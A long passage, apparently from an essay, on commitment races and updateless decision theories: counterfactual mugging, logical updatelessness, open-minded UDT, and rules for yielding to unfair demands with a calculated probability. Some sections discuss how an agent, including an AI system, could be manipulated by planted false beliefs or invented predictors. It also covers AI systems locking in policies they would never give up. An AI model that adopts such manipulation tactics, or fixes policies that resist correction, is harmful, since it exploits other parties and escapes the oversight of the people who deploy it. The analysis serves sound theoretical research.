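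In *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), DiGiovanni uses this model to explain why such agents might still fail to agree. Bob could look at Alice's program before choosing his own, say on a server they both trust. But if Alice's program can detect that he looked, she has a reason to make it demand more if he does, because he is probably looking in order to adapt to her and will probably give in.

In the demand game with a high demand of 90, Bob's expected share is 18 if both play the symmetric equilibrium. If he could secretly see Alice's demand first, he would get 10 when it was high and 90 when it was modest, or 26 on average. But if she knows that he looks, she always demands 90 and he always gets 10. Bob may therefore prefer to commit without looking. Alice doesn't need a clever program to exploit his looking, because she can wait until he looks at the server and then lock in a high demand.

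Bob could instead choose a program that starts with a high demand and lowers it if the demands clash. Alice again has a reason to respond with a clause that demands more from such programs. If Bob's program demands 90 but falls back to 10 after a clash, hers can demand 90 and get it. She couldn't exploit a program that never lowers its demand in this way. Safe Pareto improvements, which change how both sides bargain so that each ends up better off, are one attempt to reduce the harm from clashes without encouraging higher demands.

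DiGiovanni argues that the ability to make conditional commitments doesn't guarantee agreement, since an agent can lose by using it in the way that would prevent conflict. He doesn't claim that conflict is inevitable, or that risking it is always rational. Some agents will value peace enough to look at the other's commitment first and accept a worse deal.

### Beliefs instead of equilibrium

The percentages in the demand game assume that both agents are in equilibrium, so each is right about how often the other makes the high demand. DiGiovanni thinks this assumption is especially doubtful here, because an agent that learns enough about its opponent to reach equilibrium might reach an equilibrium that is worse for it, which gives it a reason not to learn. He proposes asking what each agent might believe about the other and what it would do given those beliefs.

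Doing this with the demand game leads to very different results. An agent should demand 90 whenever it thinks the other is less than 80 percent likely to do the same. If both agents are slightly too hopeful and put that probability at 70 percent, demanding 90 is worth 27 to each and being modest is worth 22, so both demand 90, fight and get nothing. If both are more pessimistic and put it at 85 percent, demanding 90 is worth only 13.5 and being modest is worth 16, so each gets 50 of the 100 units. The 64 percent chance of conflict is therefore a poor forecast for any particular pair.

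DiGiovanni considers three reasons to expect accurate beliefs anyway. One is that agents might learn from each other's past behavior, and economists have proved that such learning leads to equilibrium under certain conditions. He answers that behavior in smaller disputes may be a poor guide to behavior in a very important one, especially since agents' beliefs about each other have changed in the meantime. The commitment experiment gives some support to the idea that learning helps, since its participants wasted less money with practice. But they played many rounds for the same small stakes, and agents in a race may get only one attempt.

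Rational agents might also predict one another by introspection. This works only if there is a single rational way to reason, and DiGiovanni thinks it more likely that agents form several clusters and can predict only others in their own cluster. The last defence is that equilibrium describes how people behave, but he replies that people often depart from it even in much simpler games.

FDT seems to offer another way out. An agent that knows its opponent runs the same decision procedure can treat both demands as one choice. If each makes the high demand with probability *p*, each expects 50(1 − *p*²), which is highest when *p* is zero. Two such agents therefore make modest demands and get 50 each, whatever the size of the high demand.

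But two agents can both follow FDT without having the same decision procedure, because the procedure includes everything that leads from an agent's evidence to its choice. DiGiovanni pointed out earlier, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, that agents with the same theory can model the situation differently, notice different evidence or use different shortcuts where exact calculation is impossible. We also shouldn't expect all capable agents to arrive at the same way of bargaining, because the best way depends on which opponents an agent has met, and those will differ between agents. An FDT agent that mistakes its opponent for a twin makes a modest demand, and gets 10 if the opponent demands 90.

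### Whether capable agents would reward early commitment

Yudkowsky rejects the premise that a capable agent yields to whoever commits first. He thinks races to commit occur only among agents that respond foolishly to someone who seems committed. He would respond to an unfair demand so that the other side gained nothing by making it, however early they had committed, for instance by refusing it often enough. He developed his first decision theory because he doubted that two highly intelligent agents would have to betray each other in a prisoner's dilemma, and he recommends the same doubt about commitment races.

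In the demand game, for example, suppose a share *r* of agents refuse anything below 50, and the rest yield to any commitment. Demanding 90 earns 90(1 − *r*) on average, while demanding 50 always earns 50, so demanding 90 is worse once *r* exceeds four ninths, or about 44 percent. For a demand of 60, the threshold is one sixth. Refusing can also benefit the refuser. It gets 50 instead of 10 from each opponent that would have demanded 90 but adapts to its refusal, and nothing instead of 10 from each one that demands 90 regardless. On average, it gains from refusing if fewer than 80 percent of these opponents demand 90 regardless.

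Kokotajlo agrees with much of this. He describes the racing agents as narrow consequentialists, and expects agents that deserve to be called rational to handle such situations gracefully. He worries about the systems people will actually build. Developers might adopt a standard theory as is, or a system might pick up crude ideas about bargaining early in training and be caught in a race before it can reflect on them. He also thinks that the more agents resist exploitation, the less reason anyone has to try it, and he is optimistic overall.

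DiGiovanni makes a more fundamental objection in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions*. An agent that won't adapt to other agents' demands can't count on them to adapt to its refusals. An opponent can refuse to adapt without being stupid, because it bet, before it knew whom it would meet, that enough others would yield. A commenter in the same debate adds that an opponent could use Yudkowsky's method to enforce a different standard of fairness, by punishing other agents in proportion to how far their idea of fairness differs from its own.

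Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, is also unconvinced. He has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and reports little progress. Yudkowsky has said what he would do in one game, but Dai doesn't know how to turn that into a general decision theory, even an informal one. Dai finds it plausible that the solution is for everyone to try to win the races by being as clever as they can, or a messy mix of racing, trading and cooperating. Yudkowsky replied that he was describing properties a solution should have, and that he doesn't know how to resolve the underlying problem either.

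Dai has mentioned a reason the race might slow. An agent that follows a theory like FDT may realise that if it decides to think less in order to commit sooner, its opponents will probably decide the same, which gives it a reason to think for longer. But this again requires the agent to know how similar its opponents are to it, and agents in a race have a motive not to find that out.

Yudkowsky's view plausibly describes how sensible agents would behave once enough of them refused unfair demands and shared a standard of fairness. But nobody has yet shown how agents with different priors would reach that point, or that they would reach it before some of them had made commitments they couldn't take back.

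### CDT agents in the same race

Kokotajlo's argument doesn't require an updateless agent. His description of agents that yield to existing commitments and exploit those who come later fits CDT very well. The negotiators in the economic models also treat the other's choice as fixed and pick their best reply, as CDT recommends. CDT agents therefore also race whenever they can bind themselves. They can also use the conditional programs in DiGiovanni's model, since one program can read another by ordinary physical means.

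CDT agents enter fewer races, however, because they see no point in using commitments to influence forecasts that others have already made. An updateless agent also competes with distant or long-dead opponents, about whom it can only guess.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* grants that an updateless agent with enough sense could do what a wiser version of its earlier self would have committed to, and so avoid a clash that arose only because it had never thought of some other fair division. But it would still have a reason not to let its demand depend on the other agent's. If two updateless agents both set their demands independently, they are playing simultaneous Chicken, and they can judge whether the other will swerve only from their priors, which may differ.

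An updateless agent doesn't have to be stubborn. Suppose some opponents would demand 90 from an agent that yields. If the agent's prior is that more than 80 percent of them would also demand 90 from an agent that refuses, its best policy is to yield. If the share is below 80 percent, it holds out, even after it meets an opponent that clearly hasn't adapted.

A CDT agent that hasn't yet bound itself always yields once it sees a credible commitment. If its opponent has committed to demanding 90 units, the agent gets 10, so anyone who can commit before meeting it has a reason to make a high demand. An updateless agent that refuses to yield gets 50 from opponents that adapt to it and nothing from one that has already committed to 90.

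## Policies fixed with too little knowledge

An updateless agent relies on its prior in every choice, including whether to hold out against an opponent, but usually this makes no difference. If the best act depends on whether a light is red or blue, the best policy is to look at the light, and CDT, EDT and UDT agents all do so. The prior still matters when an act in one possible case affects what happens in another. A bounded agent has to set that prior when it knows very little, and by design it doesn't correct the resulting policy later.

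### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor who never lies tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, and will never play again.

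CDT and EDT agents keep their money, because paying now gains them nothing. A UDT agent pays, because under its prior the expected value of a policy of paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and that of a policy of refusing is zero. An FDT agent also pays, because what the predictor does after heads depends on the agent's output for tails.

If *p* is the prior probability of heads, paying is the better policy when 10,000*p* is greater than 100(1 − *p*), which means *p* is above 1 in 101. The agent would pay even if the coin landed heads only 2 percent of the time, although it could foresee losing $100 in 98 games out of 100. With a fair coin, the predictor only has to be right more than 50.5 percent of the time for paying to be better.

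*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Abram Demski, 2024) describes a version in which the predictor returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, she would have brought $10,000 every week instead. The calculation is the same each week, so a UDT agent pays forever. With a new toss each week, it would gain $4,950 a week on average, but with a single toss that landed tails, it knows it will only lose. Demski suspects that many people who would pay at first would feel foolish by the hundredth week, after handing over $10,000.

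Commenters on Nesov's post discussed another version with higher stakes. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have explained how to build safe artificial intelligence, but it landed tails, and she asks the agent to kill 15 people. One commenter agreed to do it, and another offered to destroy the visible universe for a large enough reward in the other case. A third objected that someone who seems to face such a choice has more likely gone insane. An updateless agent can allow for this if its prior gives delusions much more weight than genuine predictors. But if the prior gives genuine predictors enough weight, UDT sets no limit on what the agent will do, whereas a CDT agent that gains nothing from the killings has no reason to commit them.

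### When the coin is a digit of pi

The predictor could use a digit of pi instead of a coin, paying out if the trillionth digit is even and asking for money if it is odd. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit is logically uncertain about it, meaning that it doesn't know the answer even though the answer follows from things it does know. It gives even and odd a probability of one half each, so the calculation in favour of paying looks the same as before.

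Logical updatelessness means choosing a policy from the beliefs held before a calculation and keeping to it once the result is known. With a coin, the obvious prior is what the agent believed before the toss. The digit was always fixed, so the prior has to be what the agent believed before working it out, which depends on how long it had thought. An agent that chose its policy after a second's thought might pay for almost any digit, while one that chose after a year might already know the trillionth and refuse. The agent that pays also does so for the sake of a mathematically impossible case, whereas the other outcome of a coin toss was at least possible.

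The agent could refuse to learn the digit, but it might need the digit for something else, such as answering a quiz question. If it knew every situation it would face, it could use the digit for the quiz and ignore it when dealing with the predictor, but a bounded agent doesn't know all of those situations.

A commenter on LessWrong suggested that agents update on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It loses the reward in the pi game, but the commenter doubted that such games are common. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, replied that philosophers have found no sharp line between what we know by reasoning and what we know by observation, and that other agents might still profit by ignoring their own calculations. The commenter answered that the line is clear enough for any particular agent, since we can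 separate what it senses from what it computes.

### How more computing power can cost money

Thinking longer can also hurt an agent in a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", which Gary Drescher proposed in 2010. The predictor has less computing time than the agent, but she can prove what the agent will do without running its whole program. The agent has enough time to simulate her and learn what she predicted.

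If the agent simulates the predictor and treats the result as a fact, it takes both boxes for the same reason a CDT agent does. The predictor can prove that it will, so she leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't run the simulation, and that took one box for EDT's or FDT's reasons, would get $1,000,000.

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes that the agent think in two stages. It uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. After a short run, the agent uses the rough probabilities to choose a policy, which determines how it will use the better probabilities from a long run. If the predictor can follow the short run, the agent does best to choose a policy of taking one box, and simulating her later doesn't change what it does. If she fills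 the box whenever she is at least 95 percent sure that the agent will take only one box, the agent can take both slightly less than 5 percent of the time and earn almost $50 more on average.

For example, suppose the predictor thinks for ten minutes. If an agent chooses its policy in the first five minutes, she has time to work out the result, and it can't yet have finished simulating her. If it waits for twelve minutes, it may already know her prediction, and she can no longer take its choice into account. But if it chooses in the first second, it may not understand what the boxes are.

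Demski calls the method a dirty trick because it requires a well-chosen stopping time but gives no principle for choosing one. If the agent stops too early, it may give up control to beings that we don't think exist but that it takes seriously because its early beliefs are crude. If it stops too late, it misses gains from cooperation. One commenter asked why the agent shouldn't use an even shorter run to decide how to use the short one. Soto answered that this gives more protection from harmful knowledge but leaves more of the decision to a very ignorant version of the agent. Another commenter suggested having the agent look out for counterfactual muggings at the very start, and Demski replied that its beliefs would then be too poor for it to recognise them.

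### Learning or bargaining power

Soto argues that the difficulty has no general solution. Basing a choice on a fact helps an agent respond to its circumstances, but may also give others a way to steer it. In Chicken, a driver who always swerves when the other goes straight never crashes, but anyone who knows this can make him swerve by going straight.

The driver can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would depend on all the facts he had learned. If it didn't depend on them, he would just be acting on his prior. He therefore has to decide in advance which facts to use, and the right decision depends on his beliefs about other drivers. Drivers with different beliefs will decide differently, and two who each expect the other to give in will crash.

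Greater intelligence may not prevent such clashes, because opponents would also be more intelligent and so harder to deal with. Soto points out that as a machine improves at Go, it can beat a human more easily but not a copy of itself. He thinks it less than 50 percent likely that most superintelligent systems would settle on the same degree of updatelessness and reliably avoid commitment races.

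Competition might eliminate the most updateless agents, since they in effect bet everything on their prior. Gamblers who bet only part of their wealth each time tend to survive longer than those who maximise their expected winnings. But agents that always adapt might lose most of their resources to others that exploit them, and Soto doesn't know which effect would be stronger.

Yudkowsky objected that updatelessness never requires an agent to stay ignorant. The agent responds to each new fact as its past self would have wanted, so a fact can harm it only if someone punishes it for learning that fact. Soto agreed, and said that his description of an agent frightened of information was a simplification. He argued that the past self must still decide which facts later choices may depend on, and can decide badly. An updateless agent therefore need not fear information in general, but its policy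 still depends on its prior, and this dependence makes the policy risky when the agent is bounded.

Other commenters proposed ways around the problem. One wanted to design agents that no information could harm, but Soto thinks only complete updatelessness would achieve this, and that it would commit them to their initial beliefs forever. Another noted that an agent's policy influences only those who predict it better than chance, and that an agent can become unpredictable by using random numbers or calculations that take too much computing power to simulate. Unpredictability makes the agent harder to exploit, but Parfit's hitchhiker would die if the driver couldn't predict that he would pay. A third attributed the problem to game theory rather than updatelessness, because choices that involve several players can't be reduced to one player's choice of a policy. Soto largely accepted this,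 but thinks practical measures might still make clashes much rarer.

### Worlds the agent has ruled out

An agent that starts out knowing little needs a broad prior, which gives some probability to many possible worlds, or it can't learn which one it is in. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an agent's prior gives some probability to Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward anyone who would refuse a counterfactual mugging on Earth. A UDT agent that then finds itself on Earth may still refuse to pay the predictor, for the sake of a reward in a world that it knows doesn't exist.

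If the lizards' reward is $10,000, this happens when the prior probability of Lizard World is above about 33 percent. If the reward is $10 billion, a probability of one in two million is enough. CDT and EDT agents ignore the lizards once they have seen Earth. Demski concludes that a UDT agent with a broad prior will probably fail to learn, because it will always have a reason to act oddly for the sake of some strange world in that prior.

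A defender of UDT can answer that the agent departs from what is best on Earth only for the sake of a larger expected gain elsewhere. Demski replies that this expected gain depends on the prior, so it is a good reason only if the prior is good. Philosophers can stipulate in a decision problem that the coin is fair and that no lizards are watching, but a real agent has to find this out.

His suggested remedy is to let the agent eventually treat each fact as settled. It would then stop paying in the game with one coin, but could still learn to pay when the predictor uses new coins. But an agent that expects to update later has a reason to rewrite itself so that it won't. In 2024 Demski knew of no proof that UDT agents would want to keep their own theory either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched conditions under which several versions of UDT preserve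 themselves.

### Open-minded updatelessness

A bounded agent may also fail to think of a possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider what the agent should do when it later thinks of one. A closed-minded agent keeps to its policy, while an open-minded agent works out the prior it should have had at the start if it had known of the possibility, then switches to the policy that is best by that prior, as far as its past acts allow.

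In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a driver who predicts her perfectly. She loses nothing if she keeps going and he swerves, 1 if he keeps going and she swerves, and 10 if they crash. An ordinary driver swerves if he predicts that she won't, so her best policy is never to swerve. But she hasn't considered that some drivers are reckless and keep going whatever she does. When she sees a driver keep going, she realises that he might be reckless. If she now thinks that her prior should have given reckless drivers a probability above 10 percent, the open-minded policy is to swerve.

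Open-mindedness can save her from a crash, but an ordinary driver can take advantage of it. He keeps going to make her think of reckless drivers, and she swerves. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always follow the best policy under its revised prior and also be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer accepting some exploitation to having the agent ignore a danger it now knows about.

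With their payoffs, Alice's average loss depends on how common reckless drivers really are and how well she revises her prior:

| Share of reckless drivers | Closed-minded | Open-minded, accurate revised prior | Open-minded, revised prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 5 | 1 | 1 |

A CDT agent swerves whenever the other driver keeps going, so it always loses 1. An open-minded agent whose bad guess makes it too cautious therefore does no worse than a CDT agent in this game. But open-mindedness doesn't rule out extreme action. If Alice correctly estimates that 2 percent of drivers are reckless, she never swerves, so she crashes when she meets one of them, even though she can infer that he is reckless because an ordinary driver would have swerved.

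In the LessWrong discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, a commenter objected that a commitment loses some of its value if the agent has any way to revoke it. The reply was that the agent loses nothing in expectation, calculated with the prior it now thinks it should have had. According to Macé and colleagues, an agent may still have reasons to fix its policy, since a fixed policy may take less computation and be easier for others to predict, and the agent may distrust its later beliefs.

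Nobody has a settled method for revising the prior when a new possibility comes to light. One popular rule keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same, so someone who thought rain twice as likely as snow still thinks so after first hearing of hail. Critics point out that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, says philosophers have no satisfactory account of how beliefs should change in such cases.

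Demski would let an agent revise its prior even when it has thought of nothing new. He imagines people who want to give an AI their own prior and have narrowed it down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe by the standards of the other. They would want the AI to find out which is correct rather than act forever on an even mixture of the two. Demski thinks people are in the same position, since they are still working out which prior to endorse. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the originators of open-minded updatelessness agrees that an agent may revise its prior after reflecting on how to set priors.

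### Planted beliefs and invented predictors

Macé and colleagues show that an opponent can gain by choosing when an agent becomes aware of something. They also warn that commitment races may push AI systems to fix their policies before they have thought of important possibilities. One can infer from their argument that someone could plant a false belief in the agent before it fixes its policy.

In the demand game, for instance, where a high demand is 90 of 100 units, an updateless agent yields if its prior is that more than 80 percent of those who demand 90 would do so whatever its policy was. A rival who spreads this belief before the agent fixes its policy gets 90 instead of 50. Someone who wants the agent to fight can spread the opposite belief, that everyone backs down. An ideal agent's policy would cover what to do if the rumour turned out to be false, but a bounded agent may have fixed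 a simpler rule. A CDT agent that believed either rumour could correct itself when better evidence arrived, though a rival who can commit first doesn't need to lie to it.

Ordinary learning doesn't always correct a bad early belief either. In another of Demski's examples, an agent wrongly believes that a bridge is dangerous, so it crosses only when it is trying things at random. A troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses for that reason, and only then, so the agent's experience seems to confirm its belief.

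A manipulator might instead invent a hypothetical case. Anyone can ask for $100 by claiming that they tossed a coin, that it landed tails, and that they would have paid the agent $10,000 on heads. The agent can never check. By the figures in Nesov's example, a genuine predictor is worth $4,950 on average to an agent that pays, and each fraud costs it $100. A UDT agent that can't tell them apart therefore pays as long as it expects, under its prior, fewer than 49.5 frauds for every genuine predictor. CDT and EDT agents pay neither. Demski warns of the general danger of giving up control to beings that don't exist, but this kind of fraud is an inference from that warning.

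Persuasion shouldn't help the fraud much if the agent really is updateless. Its policy already covers what to do on hearing such a story, and a better story changes the result only if the prior links it to genuine predictors. An agent that updates and worries that it might be a simulation can be easier to persuade. A commenter on LessWrong describes a predictor who asks for $101 if a fair coin lands one way and, if it lands the other way, gives $100 to anyone she predicts would have paid. She predicts by running two simulations of the agent. When asked to pay, an agent that counts itself and its copies thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it is a simulation. It pays because it reasons that this will probably earn its real self $100. Under UDT, the agent should refuse, because the policy of paying loses 50 cents on average.

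### Dai's unsolved problems

Wei Dai himself isn't sure that UDT is even on the right track. He thinks its supporters should have presented it as evidence that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised, and not as a clear advance. He lists seven problems that he was working on, or hoped others would solve, before he mostly left the field:

- **Caring about oneself.** People seem to care especially about the particular person they are. UDT assumes values that don't depend on where in the world, or in which possible world, the agent finds itself.
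- **Races in thought.** An agent can win a commitment race by thinking less than its opponent, and nobody knows how to make logical updatelessness work in such cases.
- **Reasoning from one's own existence.** Philosophers disagree about what an observer can infer from the fact that she exists. UDT turns their theories into different preferences, and Dai asks whether that is right and where the preferences would come from.
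- **A few CDT agents among many UDT agents.** Suppose nine in ten agents follow UDT, and strangers meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of the earlier twin case. If the UDT agents cooperate, they average $900,000 and the CDT agents average $901,000.
- **Game theory.** It is more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
- **Self-knowledge.** UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which people can't do.
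- **Logical "what if" questions.** Nobody has settled how an agent should reason about what would follow if its program returned something else.

Demski reached a similar view of the game theory in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019). He concludes that UDT provides no tools for coordination among several agents, and links this to its trouble with logical uncertainty.

A researcher who studies learning agents replied to Dai that the intuition behind UDT is largely right, and that her field has made progress on several of these problems. She argued, though, that there is no best prior, because each prior does well in some worlds and badly in others. Similarly, in Chicken, a rock that can only go straight does better against an ideal agent than a copy of that agent would. Any sensible agent swerves for the rock, but two copies of the ideal agent would have to treat each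 other alike, for example by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. Dai said he would find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior turned out to be arbitrary. He also opposes building UDT into AI systems, because they would never give it up if keeping it were always the best choice by UDT's own standards.

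## Giving in with a calculated probability

An agent that receives an unfair demand can yield with a fixed probability, just low enough that the other side would have done better to propose a fair deal. Yudkowsky set out this rule in *planecrash*, a work of fiction in which children learn to divide twelve sweets. *How to Give in to Threats Without Incentivizing Them* (Samin, 2024) applies it to threats and commitments as well.

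The simplest case is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If he rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who thinks $5 each is fair could reject everything lower, which deters low offers but earns him nothing when somebody makes one anyway. Under Yudkowsky's rule, he accepts an offer of $4 with a probability slightly less than 5/6. The proposer would keep $6 if he accepted, so on average she gets slightly less than the $5 she would get from an even split. An offer of $1 would leave her $9, so he accepts it with a probability slightly less than 5/9.

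| Offer | He accepts just under | She expects | He expects about |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 83% | just under $5 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71% | just under $5 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 63% | just under $5 | $1.25 |
| $1 | 56% | just under $5 | $0.56 |

In general, let *F* be what the other side would get from a fair deal, *D* what it gets if the agent gives in to its demand, and *C* what it gets if the agent refuses. The agent gives in with a probability just below (*F* − *C*)/(*D* − *C*).

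The children in Yudkowsky's story learn that a rejection takes away the gain from an unfair offer and little more, rather than punishing the proposer. Someone who made an honest mistake about what was fair therefore loses hardly anything on average. A commenter on Samin's post proposed a simpler rule: accept with a probability equal to the share offered. This also makes an even split the proposer's best offer, but a responder who follows it rejects even splits half the time.

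### Facing a committed driver

In Samin's version of Chicken, each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. The fair arrangement is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each driver (5 − 1)/2 = 2 on average.

Suppose the other driver has committed to going straight. If the agent swerves with probability *p*, she expects 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is less than the 2 she would expect from the coin toss when *p* is below 102/105, or about 97.1 percent. If *p* is 97 percent, she expects 1.85 and the agent loses 3.97 on average. The agent would lose 1 by always swerving and 100 by never swerving.

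Whether the extra loss is worthwhile depends on how many drivers would go straight whatever the agent's policy was. Let *b* be the share who commit blindly, and suppose the rest predict the agent and do what is best for them. They drive straight at an agent that always swerves, so that agent loses 1 in every encounter. They agree to the coin toss with an agent that follows the rule, and also with one that never swerves for a committed driver. The average results are then:

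- Always swerve: −1.
- Swerve 97 percent of the time: 2(1 − *b*) − 3.97*b*.
- Never swerve: 2(1 − *b*) − 100*b*.

The rule beats always swerving if fewer than about half of the drivers commit blindly, whereas never swerving beats always swerving only if fewer than about 3 percent do. Among policies that deter the drivers who can predict the agent, the rule loses least to those who commit blindly. A UDT agent facing this population would therefore follow the rule if its prior put *b* below one half, and would always swerve otherwise. A CDT agent that hasn't already bound itself to the rule always swerves for a committed driver.

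The rule makes a large difference in Mechanical Blackmail, where publication would cost the blackmailer and her target $1,000,000 each. The target can pay her $1,000 with a probability just under 1,000/1,001 and still leave her with an expected loss. If she threatens him anyway, he loses about $2,000 on average. Always refusing is better than always paying only if refusers are threatened less than a thousandth as often as payers. Following the rule is better than always paying if those who follow it are threatened less than about half as often as payers.

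Giving in with a calculated probability helps much less when the threat is cheap to carry out. In the earlier example, Alice demands $1,000 and can destroy Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500. Bob can pay at most a third of the time without making the threat profitable, so he loses about $7,000 on average whenever she makes it. His policy beats always paying only if fewer than about 14 percent of threateners would make the threat regardless of his policy, compared with 10 percent for always refusing.

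### Payoffs, dice and final offers

To calculate the probability, the agent must know what the other side could gain and lose. Samin advises someone who knows nothing about a threatener's payoffs to refuse. Someone with partial knowledge should give in with a probability low enough to be certain of not rewarding the threat. If the other driver's loss from a crash could be anywhere from 20 to 100, the agent has to assume 20 and swerve less than 88 percent of the time. It then loses almost 13 on average against a committed driver, so this policy does better than always swerving only if fewer than about 20 percent of drivers commit blindly.

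This rule also gives the other driver a reason to exaggerate how bad a crash would be for her, whereas in ordinary Chicken she would gain by seeming not to mind one. If her payoff from a crash is −50 and she convinces the agent that it is −1,000, the agent swerves 99.7 percent of the time and her expected payoff is 4.84 instead of 2.

The proposer's alternatives matter too. Yudkowsky (2013) warns in *Cooperating with Agents with Different Ideas of Fairness, While Resisting Exploitation* that refusing a bad deal is no deterrent if the other side can get the same deal from someone else. Suppose the proposer in the ultimatum game can earn $3 elsewhere after a rejection, and the responder still thinks $5 each is fair. He can then accept $4 only two thirds of the time.

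The agent also needs a random device that its opponent can check but can't predict. If she could foresee the draw, she would make her demand only when the agent was going to give in. If she couldn't check the device, the agent could avoid a few crashes by claiming to use it but always giving in. A track record is weak evidence, since an observer would need to watch about 100 encounters to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an agent that gives in 97 percent of the time refuse even once. A commenter asked how anyone could announce such a policy in real life without being accused of gambling with lives. Samin suggested publishing statistics on how one had acted in similar situations.

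Both sides must also know what the demand was. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) models a claimant who takes some share of a resource and a responder who sees the claim only imperfectly. Conflict sometimes occurs even though each knows the other's preferences, and it becomes more likely as the responder's view gets worse. If they meet repeatedly, the responder can deter greedy claims as long as both see the same signal of the claim, but deterrence may be impossible if only the responder sees it.

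The rule is also easy to exploit if a rejected proposer can try again. Suppose she offers $1, then $2, and so on up to $5, and the responder judges each offer separately. She expects $8.33 and he expects $1.67. He could decide to consider only fair offers after the first rejection, but Samin points out that she can then open with $1 and fall back on $5, which gives her about $7. Samin suggests that the responder instead reject everything until she reaches her final offer, and only then use the random device. The commenter who raised the problem was not satisfied, because people sometimes have honest reasons to improve an offer, such as finding that their alternative was worse than they thought. A responder often can't tell this from a bargaining tactic.

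### When both sides think they are being fair

Two agents can both follow the rule and still clash if they disagree about what is fair. Suppose each player in the ultimatum game thinks they deserve more than half of the $10. The proposer asks for the share she considers fair, and the responder accepts with a probability that leaves her, on average, with slightly less than he thinks she deserves.

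| Each thinks it deserves | They agree | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | none |
| $5.50 | 82% | $4.50 | $3.68 | $1.82 |
| $6.00 | 67% | $4.00 | $2.67 | $3.33 |
| $7.00 | 43% | $3.00 | $1.29 | $5.71 |
| $8.00 | 25% | $2.00 | $0.50 | $7.50 |

Even small disagreements are expensive, but much less so than never accepting an unfair offer, which would waste the whole $10 in every row but the first. The rule would also reduce the damage in the example from *The Commitment Races problem*, where two systems use different standard definitions of a fair division. If the first system demands 67 of 100 units and the second thinks 50 each is fair, the second gives in about 75 percent of the time. If instead the second demands 50 and the first thinks the second deserves only 33, the first gives in about 67 percent of the time.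 They would fight in a quarter to a third of cases instead of all of them.

In his 2013 post, Yudkowsky proposed a way to waste less when the game allows compromises. Two agents play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, worth 12 to each if they always cooperate and 8 to each if they always defect. One thinks 12 each is fair, while the other thinks it deserves 13 and its opponent 11. If the first agent accepted 11 for itself and 13 for the other, it would reward others for adopting slanted ideas of fairness. But it can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other, because the other then gets less than the 12 it would have got by agreeing to an equal split, and both still get more than 8. Each side can make a series of such offers, each worse for both than the one before, until they meet. Random refusal achieves something similar in games without such outcomes.

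A commenter on that post suggested giving each agent what the other thinks it deserves. If both players claim $6 of the $10, each gets $4 and they waste only $2. The objection was that an agent would then lose nothing by adopting a standard that left the other with almost nothing, so even a slightly spiteful agent would do it. This is why Yudkowsky's rule leaves the other side slightly worse off for making an unfair demand, rather than just as well off.

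*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turns the idea into a formal procedure and proves that some outcome is acceptable to every agent, as long as each agent always has an acceptable response to what the others do and its responses don't change abruptly. In one example, full cooperation is worth 1 to each of two agents, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8. For every unit an agent falls short of 1.1, it insists that the other get 0.1 less than 0.8. They end up with about 0.77 each, which is less than the 0.8 each thought the other deserved.

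An agent can gain by exaggerating its fair share against an opponent who adapts, but not against one whose demands are fixed. The rule protects whatever standard of fairness an agent uses, even an unfair one. If a responder thinks he deserves $8 and follows the rule, a proposer expects slightly less than $2 from any lower offer, so a CDT proposer who can predict him offers $8.

The children in the story reject fewer offers over time because their ideas of fairness converge. A commenter asked whether an agent should revise its idea of fairness after many rejections, since this could make it exploitable again. Samin thinks agents with nothing in common probably shouldn't, and certainly shouldn't move towards an asymmetric split. The commenter worried that without revision, the losses in complicated real disputes could be almost as bad as those from never giving in.

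*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) also proposes a way to stop slightly incompatible demands from ending in disaster. The post originally argued that agents could avoid the race altogether by not simulating each other until they had committed. A correction four days later acknowledged a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, but maintained that the method might stop a small overlap in demands from escalating.

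### An opponent who expected a different policy

Most of the case for the rule depends on opponents learning about it before they commit. But an opponent may have already committed, expecting to meet agents that yield, so DiGiovanni's objection to Yudkowsky's view of commitment races applies here too. He argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that a policy of this kind solves the whole problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt it or opponents choose their best reply to it, and he sees no reason to be confident of either.

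An opponent has a similar opportunity after an agent adopts a policy but before the agent can prove that it has. In DiGiovanni's 2026 bargaining model, an agent may want to follow a sophisticated program before it can credibly commit to it, and its opponent may lock in a high demand in the meantime. Each agent could refuse to receive any news of the other's commitments until it can prove its own, to show that the other can't influence it by committing early.

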